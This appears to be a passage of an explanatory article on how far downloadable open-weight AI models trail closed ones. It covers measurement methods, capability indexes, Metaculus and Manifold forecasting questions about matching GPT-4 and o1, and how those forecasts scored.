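# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones: forecasts compared with measurements

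## What the open-weight lag is and how it is measured

The open-weight lag is how far behind, in time, the best AI models that anyone can download are compared with the best models that companies keep on their own servers. Some developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, post the finished model online as a file, while others keep the file and sell access to it. Nobody can recall a file once people have copied it, so the lag also roughly indicates how soon an ability that first appears in a closed model, useful or dangerous, will be available to everyone. Forecasters have been predicting the lag since 2023, and several groups now measure it. Their figures for 2026 range from about three months to about ten, partly because they do not all measure the same thing.

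### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A language model consists of an architecture, which specifies the calculations a computer performs, and weights, the numbers learned in training that those calculations use to turn an input into an output. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model does not release its weights, so outsiders can use the model only through an app or a programming interface, if at all.

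"Open-source" is formally a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI system to come with its weights, the complete code for training and running it, and an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Hardly any developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviews sixteen notable open releases and finds none that includes the data recipe.

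The term "open-source" is often used more loosely. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025, it called the model "fully open-source" (DeepSeek, 2025), though the announcement offers code, weights and a technical report but no training data. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) applies "fully open" to any model under a recognised open-source licence, such as Apache or MIT, which R1 uses. These differences matter little for the lag, which depends on the day outsiders could first download the weights. A developer's promise to release them later does not count. Models whose licences restrict use are less clear-cut. The research group Epoch AI, whose data many of the measurements use, labels them separately but still counts them as open-weight.

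### A lag in months and a gap in points

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. The closed frontier on a benchmark is the best score that any publicly available closed model has reached by a given date. The score gap is the difference between that score and the best open-weight model's score on the same date. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model reaching the same score.

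Just before R1 appeared, the best downloadable model in Epoch AI's tests was Phi-4. It scored 20 percentage points below OpenAI's o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 29 points below it on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition math problems. These score gaps alone do not show how many months open models needed to catch up.

Converting a score gap into a time lag depends on how fast the closed frontier is moving. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index of general capability since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. A gap of 7 points therefore equals a lag of six months at the faster pace and fourteen months at the slower one, so the lag can shrink even if the score gap stays the same.

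Converting a score gap into a time lag is imprecise even when the pace of progress is known. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026, but at a pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the top score rises in jumps. If a closed model beats the record by ten points today and an open model beats the old record by one point tomorrow, the lag is one day and the score gap is nine points.

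### The threshold method

The commonest way to measure the lag is to pick a score, find the date on which a closed model first reached it, find the date on which an open-weight model first reached it, and subtract:

$$\text{lag}(s) = t_{\text{open}}(s) - t_{\text{closed}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the chosen score, and each $t$ is the release date of the first model of its kind to score at least $s$. Researchers repeat the calculation for a series of scores on each benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, a 17-benchmark study that Ihle (2026) announced in May 2026, mostly uses scores five percentage points apart, starting at 5%.

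The study's own example is o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page gives it 82% on MATH Level 5, while leading closed models from the months before had scored just over 50%. Phi-4 was 29 points behind o1, so it scored at most 71%. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, scored 93%. The lag at the 80% threshold is therefore the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1, which is 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

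Results differ on other tests. The scores below come from the same page and from Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)* page, which covers the original R1 and DeepSeek's update of 28 May 2025.

| Benchmark | o1-preview | R1, January 2025 | R1, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 82% | 93% | 97% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mock contest mathematics) | 31% | 53% | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 50% | 69% | 76% |
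| SimpleBench (conceptual reasoning) | 42% | 31% | 41% |
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) | 48% | 36% | 42% |

The row for WeirdML, a test Ihle runs, shows how the measured lag depends on the score chosen as the threshold. On these models' scores alone, o1-preview was the first closed model to pass 35%, 40% and 45%. The original R1 passed 35% 130 days later. R1's May update passed 40%, for a lag of 258 days unless another open model got there first. Neither version reached 45%, so the lag at that threshold had not yet ended.

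R1's apparent clear win on GPQA Diamond is misleading for a different reason. o1-preview was not an advance on that benchmark, because Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 54% in June 2024. R1's 69% should instead be compared with the first closed model to pass 65%, so the 130 days between o1-preview and R1 don't measure the lag on this benchmark.

The choice of closed model matters as much. DeepSeek advertised R1 as on par with the full o1, which OpenAI had released on 17 December 2024. If that claim is right, the lag was 34 days.

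Most of the work in measuring the lag is deciding which crossings to trust, since the calculation itself is simple subtraction. A benchmark that skipped an important model will date a crossing too late, which makes the lag too long if the missing model is open and too short if it is closed. *How far behind are open models?* therefore drops a rung when an untested model would probably have changed the lag substantially. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made the first round of these judgements, and the study's human authors then overruled some of its rejections. The study counts a pair of models only once per benchmark, even if the pair appears on several rungs, so that one large improvement does not dominate the average.

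Luck can also inflate the measured lag. The first model to reach a given score tends to be one that scored slightly above its true level, and if a benchmark's operators test more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances at a lucky score. The shortage of benchmarks that cover both kinds of model well, over several years and under identical conditions, limits the method more than any problem with the arithmetic.

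*How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag without fixed score levels. It takes each open-weight model that beat all earlier open ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, and finds the earliest closed model with the same score. By this measure, DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind Claude 3 Opus, and the more recent GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The lag behind a closed model with the same score does not show how long an open model will need to match the strongest closed model now on sale.

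### Looking back and looking forward

It is not obvious whether the 130 days between o1-preview and R1 are the lag for September 2024, when the closed model set the standard, or for January 2025, when the open model arrived.

Filing the figure under January gives the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago closed models were at the level of today's best open-weight model. Filing it under September gives the forward-looking lag, which is how long after a given closed model's release open-weight models take to reach its level. People who want to know when they can download a model as good as today's best closed one need the forward-looking lag, which can only be forecast because that open-weight model does not exist yet. The backward-looking lag can be measured with models that people have already tested.

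Averaging only the cases where open models have already caught up underestimates the forward-looking lag, because it leaves out the slower cases. Suppose closed models reach four new levels on 1 January, and open models will match them after 3, 5, 10 and 14 months. The true average is 8 months, but an analyst who looks at the end of June sees only the first two matches and reports an average of 4. Statisticians call this problem censoring. It is worst for the newest closed models, which are the ones people most want to know about. If these averages were charted over time, the lag would seem to shrink towards the present even if the true lag had stayed the same.

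Backward-looking figures avoid this problem because every crossing they include has both a closed-model date and an open-model date, so recent years are treated the same way as earlier ones. However, when an open model passes several capability levels at once, it closes old gaps along with recent ones, and all of them are recorded under its release date. *How far behind are open models?* has a data point of about ten months for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. In reply to a reader's objection, the authors agree that the model itself was less than ten months behind. The figure measures how long one particular gap had been open before Kimi K2.5 closed it.

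The lag also grows between open releases. It is smallest on the day an open model is released, then increases by a month every month until a better open model follows. A series that records only crossings will not show this growth until the next crossing.

### Putting different tests on one scale

R1 beat o1-preview in mathematics and lost to it on SimpleBench, so whether it had caught up depends on the test. A capability index resolves such cases by combining many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also points out that most single benchmarks are saturated within months or a few years. A benchmark cannot separate two models if it is so easy that both get nearly everything right, or so hard that both score zero.

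Simple averaging will not do, because different models have sat different tests. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, was built for exactly this situation. It supposes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is a slope for how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on its scale. WeirdML has a shallow slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a steep one of 0.21, so a model of capability 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. The same calculation can be reversed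 to compare models that took different tests. If one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 39%, and another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%, the two are about equally capable.

A computer estimates the difficulties, slopes and capabilities together by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Models that have taken several tests link those tests to one another. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, since adding ten to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so whoever builds the index has to fix the scale using reference points.

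Two simplifications affect the measured lag. Classical item response theory models individual questions, but Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its weight. The formula also gives each model a single capability score, even though models are better at some kinds of task than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that relies on images. An open model that is months behind in one field and level in another gets a single lag between the two.

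### How a forecasting question works

Most forecasts about open models come from websites where many people assign probabilities to the same event. On Metaculus, one of the largest, each question has resolution criteria, which are written rules for settling it. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract, and they override any background text on the page that conflicts with them. Some questions have yes-or-no answers. For others, the answer is a date, and forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates, often reserving some for dates after the range.

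The community prediction is the median of users' current forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In an example on the site, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, it falls to 50%, even though the other two forecasts haven't changed. In a prediction market, people instead buy and sell shares that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the probability.

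Metaculus also leaves some questions unscored. It resolves a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the criteria do not fit them, for instance because an organisation changed the way it compiles the data. Questions about open models can be annulled for several reasons. For example, a question might ask whether an "open-source" model will top a certain leaderboard by a certain date. If a model with downloadable weights, a restrictive licence and no published training data then takes first place, and the criteria do not define "open-source", careful readers can disagree about the answer.

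For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* works through a forecast of 70% for an event that then occurs. The forecaster gave 0.7 to "yes", which turned out to be 1, and 0.3 to "no", which turned out to be 0:

$$(1 - 0.7)^2 + (0 - 0.3)^2 = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18$$

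Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident but wrong one scores 2, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5 whatever happens. Many people use only the first of the two squared errors, which halves every score, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. Metaculus reports a score of 0.108 for its community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021, presumably on the halved scale.

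The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Metaculus ranks its users with a different proper rule, according to its *Scores FAQ*. That rule uses the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily. Under either rule, a single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that doesn't happen gets a poor Brier score of 1.28, but may still have judged the odds correctly.

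## Forecasts of when an open model would match GPT-4

For most of 2023 and 2024, forecasters measured open models against GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023 without publishing its weights. On the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, they answered about ten questions on when, or whether, people would be able to download a model as good. The best single answer is 23 July 2024, about sixteen months after GPT-4's release, when Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. The date depends on which GPT-4 is meant, because OpenAI sold several models under that name and open models caught up with some of them months before others.

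### The questions and their criteria

Metaculus hosted two of the questions. *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) asked whether a model at least as capable as the "original GPT-4" would be widely available for download before 1 January 2025. It opened on 28 September 2023 and resolved Yes on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The wording avoids two common disputes, because "original" excludes OpenAI's later upgrades and "available for download" makes the licence terms mostly irrelevant. *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* had a later deadline, the end of 2026, and its title doesn't specify the version of GPT-4 or the licence terms required. It also resolved Yes, about two years or more before the deadline.

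Manifold is a prediction market where anyone can write a question, other people bet play money on it, and the writer usually decides the outcome. Its markets on GPT-4 used a variety of tests:

- Manifold's *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* used AlpacaEval, on which a language model acts as judge and compares each model's answers with those of a reference model. An open model had to come within 1% of GPT-4's win rate by 1 January 2025, under any judge. The market would also resolve Yes if OpenAI opened GPT-4 itself.
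- Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* required an average of at least 86.4%, GPT-4's own score, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.
- Manifold's *Will an Open Source Large Language Model Surpass GPT-4 in Elo Rating* used Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce chess-style Elo ratings, and an open model had to have a higher one than GPT-4 by 31 December 2024.
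- Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* required a Meta model to beat GPT-4's average on three tests by the end of 2024. They were MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a short scene) and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles).
- Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* let traders spread their bets over periods from 2023 to 2026. An open model had to match or beat GPT-4 on at least three general-purpose benchmarks that were standard at the time.
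- Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* named its opponent as GPT-4-1106, the "Turbo" version that OpenAI released in November 2023. An open model had to beat it on "at least X" major benchmarks, and the research community had to agree that it was better. The market's creator promised to specify X later and never did.

Another market was on whether an open model would be "as good as GPT4" by June 2024. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo ran one on whether a "GPT4 or better" model would be available for download by the end of 2024. He and the creator of the MMLU market agreed that their two questions were nearly the same.

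### Whether forecasters saw it coming

Both Metaculus questions closed at 99%. That forecast earns an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0002 if the event happens, but it was easy to make once Llama 3.1 405B was out. Judging foresight requires the probabilities from months earlier. No dated history of the probabilities has turned up for any of these questions, so the table gives the latest known figure for each and the date of the saved page that shows it.

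| Question | Forecasters | Latest known probability | Date of the figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, download before 2025 | 108 | 99% | Closing value | Yes, 23 July 2024 |
| Metaculus, open-source before 2027 | 63 | 99% | Closing value | Yes |
| Manifold, Chatbot Arena | 40 | 94% | September 2024 | Not known |
| Manifold, AlpacaEval | Not known | 83% | January 2025 | Not known |
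| Manifold, MMLU | Not known | None found | – | Not known |
| Manifold, Meta model | 22 | None found | – | Yes, 3 January 2025 |
| Manifold, beat GPT-4-1106 | 73 | 76% | January 2025 | N/A (cancelled) |
| Manifold, release in second half of 2024 | 8 | 88% | July 2025 | Not known |
| Manifold, "as good as GPT4" by June 2024 | Not known | 12% | January 2025 | Not known |

Every price here dates from after Meta's release, so none of them can show that forecasters were right in advance. Several are oddly low given that timing. The AlpacaEval market stood at 83% in January 2025, after its deadline had passed and open models' 2024 results were already fixed. That price mostly reflects doubt about how the creator would settle the question.

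The download question has the closest thing to a usable record. Metaculus set 29 September 2023, one day after the question opened, as the time for a one-off "spot" score. The community prediction at that time would be a real forecast, made ten months before the event, but the figure is missing. The question's page gives the community a "peer score" of 5.0, but the community's probability can't be worked out from that score because it only compares the community with individual forecasters.

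Metaculus also gives the community a baseline score of 22.0 on the before-2027 question. On this scale, a constant forecast of 50% earns zero and certainty in the right answer earns 100. Metaculus averages the score over the whole period for which it planned to keep the question open, and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. A score of 22 could therefore come from a forecast of 58% held for the full period, or from 99% held for a little over a fifth of it. Since the question resolved early, the community's forecast was probably somewhere between 58% and 99%, but we can't estimate it more precisely from the score.

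Two forecasts, given in words rather than numbers, predate the first open model to match GPT-4. At the end of December 2023, the newsletter *AI 44 Copyright Confrontation* correctly said that 2024 would "presumably" see "4-level AI out of the bottle". The other is in a set of predictions for 2024, written in late 2023 and reproduced on Manifold. The French company Mistral had said it would open-source a GPT-4-level model during 2024. The forecaster expected that this model would probably be more than a year behind when it arrived, and that OpenAI might well have moved on to GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 by then.

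The first part was correct. Mistral Large 2 came out on 24 July 2024, one day after Llama 3.1 405B and 498 days after GPT-4. Its weights were downloadable for non-commercial use. Epoch AI scores it at 127.60 on its capability index, compared with 125.96 for the original GPT-4. The second part was too optimistic about OpenAI, which released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Neither forecast included a probability, so a Brier score can't be calculated for either.

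### Which GPT-4?

Traders on the AlpacaEval market pointed out its main weakness, which was that its wording didn't make clear which version of GPT-4 it meant. One asked "Which GPT-4?" and another asked whether it included GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. A third argued that the market should resolve on Nemotron if it meant the original GPT-4.

Nvidia released Nemotron 340B, a downloadable model, in June 2024. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia releases free LLMs that match GPT-4 in some benchmarks*, human evaluators rated it comparable to or better than GPT-4-1106 on text tasks such as summarising and brainstorming. Nvidia made this comparison itself, on a limited range of tasks. Someone who accepted it could still say that an open model had matched a newer version of GPT-4 a month before Llama 3.1 405B was released.

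Epoch AI's index scores the versions on a single scale. The third column lists the open-weight model that appears to have been the first to score higher than each version.

| OpenAI model and release date | Index score | First open-weight model above it | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 125.96 | Llama 3.1 405B (129.05), 23 July 2024 | 497 |
| GPT-4, 13 June 2023 | 121.80 | Llama 3 70B (122.65), 18 April 2024 | 310 |
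| GPT-4 Turbo, 9 April 2024 | 127.64 | Llama 3.1 405B (129.05), 23 July 2024 | 105 |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 128.91 | Llama 3.1 405B (129.05), 23 July 2024 | 71 |

The June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores four points lower than the original, though their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the update may not have been weaker. By these scores, an open model matched the June version in April 2024 and the original in July, so the date of the match depends on which version a forecaster meant by "GPT-4".

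This makes the 12% forecast for June 2024 impossible to score, even if a date for it were found. If "GPT4" meant the original version, the index suggests no open model had matched it by June, and the forecast would get a good Brier score of 0.03. If it meant the June 2023 version, Llama 3 70B had already matched it, and the score would be a very poor 1.55.

Against GPT-4o, open models still looked well behind in the spring of 2024. Manifold's *What will the highest elo of an open-source model on chatbot arena* (2024) records the Chatbot Arena ratings on 24 May: 1287 for GPT-4o and 1203 for Llama 3 70B, the best open model. Under the standard Elo formula, an 84-point difference means that GPT-4o should win about 62% of votes between the two:

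$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-84/400}} \approx 0.62$$

Traders on that market later forecast that the best open model would have a rating of 1286 at the end of 2024, almost exactly GPT-4o's rating in May. They were still trading in mid-December. They seem to have expected open models to take about seven months to match the first GPT-4o in voters' preferences, compared with 71 days on Epoch AI's index. The comparison is rough because Chatbot Arena recalculates its ratings as new votes come in.

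### Leaked test questions and disputed licences

A model can also do well on a benchmark because it was trained on the questions, which circulate online. It may then reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination. In November 2023 LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, demonstrated this in a post called *Catch me if you can! How to beat GPT-4 with a 13B model*. The group trained a model with only 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions, and the model reached roughly GPT-4's level on several benchmarks, including MMLU.

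A trader on the MMLU market cited this post, argued that an open model had "technically" met the criterion already, and asked whether a contaminated result should count, since the written criteria didn't exclude one. Resolving the market Yes on those grounds would have been badly misleading. Llama 2 13B, Meta's ordinary model of the same size from July 2023, scores 105.26 on Epoch AI's index, 21 points below the original GPT-4.

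Contamination probably also affected the Meta market, the only one that settled on benchmark scores. The market listed GPT-4's results as 95.3% on HellaSwag, 86.4% on MMLU and 96.3% on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.6% on MMLU and 96.9% on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, but Meta reported no HellaSwag score, probably because of contamination. The market's creator left out HellaSwag, considered Llama's higher Chatbot Arena rating, and resolved the market Yes on 3 January 2025.

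That decision was reasonable, although it departed from the written rule. To win on the original three-test average, Llama would have needed more than 92.5% on HellaSwag, nearly three points less than GPT-4's score. The two remaining comparisons weren't exactly equivalent either. On MMLU, GPT-4 was first shown some solved examples (a "few-shot" test), while Llama saw none and reasoned step by step before answering.

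Disagreement about what counts as "open-source" was a bigger problem. The MMLU market's creator would have counted any model whose weights people outside the company could get, even if hackers had stolen and leaked them, because the aim was to forecast misuse and the spread of the technology. The Chatbot Arena rating market required that the public could legally download the weights and publish the model's outputs. The market on beating GPT-4-1106 required a "codebase freely available to the public", but its traders could not agree on what a language model's codebase is.

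Some of them thought Llama 3.1 405B qualified, because Meta had published code for running it. Others thought the rule excluded it. One asked, "Is this market just a bet on how this question will get answered?" Another, who thought No was the better reading, placed an order to bet on No at a price of 35%, to hedge against the site's moderators reading the rule differently. The market's question was the most explicit about which GPT-4 a model had to match, and it attracted 73 traders, more than any other Manifold market here with a known count. It ended as N/A, without a Yes or No answer, in May 2025 or later.

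### How firm the date is

The July 2024 date depends mainly on the original GPT-4's score of 125.96 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within 0.25 points of that score on 7 June 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B then passed it by three points. The 0.25-point gap is far too small to be meaningful, since Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the original GPT-4 runs from 121.50 to 133.96. The range for Llama 3.1 405B, 126.47 to 133.63, lies entirely within that range.

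The lag depends on where GPT-4's true score falls in that range. If it were at the bottom, Llama 3 70B would have matched it in April 2024, after 13 months. If it were at the top, DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, would have fallen just short, and the first match would be DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, after 22 months. Both extremes are much less likely than something near the middle. The full uncertainty is wider than this range, however, because the calculation treats the open models' own scores as exact.

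Other evidence supports a date in mid-2024. On 8 March, the software developer Simon Willison listed several new closed models that could compete with GPT-4. He noted that there had been none a month earlier and was disappointed that none of the new models had downloadable weights. Nemotron's favourable comparison with GPT-4-1106 came in June, and Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4's published MMLU score in July. Open models thus took sixteen months to clearly match GPT-4, but OpenAI's closed competitors had needed nearly a year, and the open match came only four and a half months after Willison's post.

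### Sixteen months behind, or 71 days

By one measure, Llama 3.1 405B was sixteen months late. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that it was only 71 days behind on the day its weights came out. Both figures are correct because they measure the gap from different closed models.

Raschka looks back from Llama's release to the first closed model with at least the same score, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Seventy-one days before 23 July 2024 was 13 May, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. The sixteen-month figure looks forward from the original GPT-4 to the first open model that passed it. Since Llama was the open model in both cases, the longer lag contains the shorter one:

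$$\underbrace{426}_{\text{GPT-4 to GPT-4o}} + \underbrace{71}_{\text{GPT-4o to Llama 3.1 405B}} = 497 \text{ days}$$

OpenAI therefore spent fourteen of the sixteen months getting from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, a gain of only about three points by Epoch AI's measure. Because closed models improved so slowly, an open model that passed GPT-4 didn't have to be much better to match GPT-4o as well. If closed models had advanced as fast in those months as they did after September 2024, the same Llama would still have been sixteen months behind GPT-4, but much further behind the best closed model.

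Epoch AI's scores suggest that no closed model had reached Llama's level before May 2024, when Raschka's chart begins, and so that 71 days is not too short. The strongest closed models from the months before GPT-4o, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all score between about 127 and 128, below Llama's 129.05. The lag may in fact be shorter than 71 days, because GPT-4o scores 0.14 points below Llama on Epoch AI's index. By that measure, the first closed model at Llama's level is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 20 June 2024, and the lag is 33 days. Because the difference between GPT-4o and Llama is so small, it is safest to say that Llama was one to two and a half months behind.

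The same scores show how abruptly a backward-looking lag can change. On 22 July 2024, the best open model on the index was Qwen2-72B, whose level closed models had first reached 496 days earlier, with the original GPT-4. The next day, the lag fell to 33 days.

Choosing a version of GPT-4 between those two gives an intermediate figure. A commenter on Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* considered Llama 3.1 405B "fully on par" with the GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023, putting the gap at about eight months, and argued that open models had not been a full year behind for most of 2024. That is correct when counting back from Llama's release. But the forecasting questions were about how long people would have to wait for an open model to match GPT-4, and that wait was sixteen months from GPT-4's release.

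## Forecasts about open models after GPT-4

GPT-4 was a fixed target, so an open model had to pass it only once. Other forecasts concerned the closed frontier, which keeps advancing, or later models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On the best-documented frontier question, the community put the chance of Yes at 15% days before the deadline, and the question resolved Yes. Forecasters who expected open models to catch up with o1 within a year were right.

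### The Metaculus question about the frontier

RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* whether one would exist at the start of 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028. The question opened on 10 October 2023 and drew 126 forecasters. It belongs to Metaculus' *Effective Institutions Project* (2023), a series about uncertainties facing the world's most important institutions.

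The first part resolved No, as the community expected. Its baseline score was 91.8, and for a yes-or-no question that score can be turned back into a probability. If $p$ is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, a constant forecast earns $100(1 + \log_2 p)$ points, so

$$p = 2^{(91.8/100) - 1} = 2^{-0.082} \approx 0.94$$

The community therefore estimated a roughly 6% chance that there would be a frontier open model on 1 January 2024. No open model had matched even the original GPT-4 by then, so the answer "No" is easy to defend.

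For the second part, Metaculus showed a community prediction in late December 2024 of 15% for 1 January 2025, 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028. The second part resolved Yes for 2025, which gives the 15% forecast a very poor Brier score of 1.45. On a linked question, eighteen people gave a frontier open model a 20% chance both if an AI won a coding competition in 2024 and if none did. No AI won, and Metaculus resolved the forecast for that case Yes.

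Almost everything relevant to 1 January 2025 was public by late December, so the 15% forecast is unlikely to have come from a bad guess about future technology. Some forecasters may not have updated in months, and others probably read "frontier" more strictly than whoever resolved the question. Phi-4, the best open model in Epoch AI's tests at that time, was well behind o1 in science and mathematics, so the Yes resolution makes sense only if a "frontier" model could be some way behind the best closed one.

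Metaculus annulled the 2026 part of the question, likely because of a problem with the criteria. It lists the question as resolved on 21 October 2025, ten weeks before 1 January 2026, so the annulment can't have come from a dispute over which models existed on that day.

### Why a moving frontier is harder to settle

Metaculus could permanently resolve its question about the original GPT-4 on the day Llama 3.1 405B came out, but the answer to a question about the current frontier can change back. An open model might match the best closed one in December and be well behind it in January, so the result for 1 January depends on who released what in the preceding weeks. DeepSeek's R1 came out nineteen days after 1 January 2025, too late to count for that date.

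The tests used to compare models also change. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, o1 "reset the choice of benchmarks, along with the gap". Grade-school mathematics had become too easy to test its abilities, so evaluators moved to the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very specialised academic questions. Anyone writing criteria in October 2023 could name only the tests that existed then. This matters much less for a fixed target such as GPT-4's MMLU score, which is still a usable threshold. But when the target is the current frontier and every leading model scores about 90% on a test, an open model will look level with them however far behind it is elsewhere.

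The question writer also has to decide how close an open model must come to the best closed model to count as having caught up. Requiring the top score makes the answer depend on tiny differences between models, while allowing a margin means choosing its size in points or months.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes an expert panel, LEAP, whose organisers ask for separate forecasts of the benchmark scores of open-source and proprietary models in 2025, 2027 and 2030. Subtracting one forecast from the other gives an expected score gap without anyone having to define "frontier", though the benchmark must remain hard enough until 2030 to distinguish the models.

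### Compute as a target

Forecasters can also compare open and closed models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). In Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude*, they predict when the public will be able to download models trained with 10, 100 or more times GPT-4's compute. Only seven people had answered by about the start of 2025. For one of these multiples, their median date was 23 August 2027, and the middle half of their probability ran from August 2026 to November 2028. With so few forecasters, one or two more could shift those dates considerably.

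There is also a more basic problem with using compute to track the lag. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many models and gives their scores on its capability index:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 1 | 125.96 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated (open) | May 2025 | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.19 | 142.19 |
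| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 24 | 147.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | August 2025 | $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.23 | 140.79 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 3.1 | 150.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.20 | 146.46 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.28 | 148.22 |

All four open models beat GPT-4 by at least 14 points with less than a third of its compute. The clearest case is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It reached the level of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, 202 days after Grok 4's release and with about 1/86 of Grok 4's compute. Measured by compute instead of performance, Kimi K2.5 still trailed GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

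Epoch AI marks its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but even if the Grok 4 estimate were ten times too high, Kimi K2.5 would still have used far less compute than Grok 4.

One reason for the difference is a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. Epoch AI puts the compute for its July 2025 version at $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Training compute rises roughly in proportion to the parameters in use, so training a model with all 235 billion active on the same data would have taken about

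$$4.8 \times 10^{24} \times \frac{235}{22} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP},$$

or more than twice GPT-4's total. Such a model would probably have been more capable than Qwen3-235B, so this isn't a pure saving, but it shows how loosely a compute total tracks a model's size. An open model with ten times GPT-4's compute could arrive exactly when the seven forecasters expect, and that would say little about how far open models were behind in performance.

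### Catching up with o1

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Within weeks, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that an open-source alternative to o1 would surpass it across a range of benchmarks in the coming year (Fortune, 2024). DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, about three months after that forecast.

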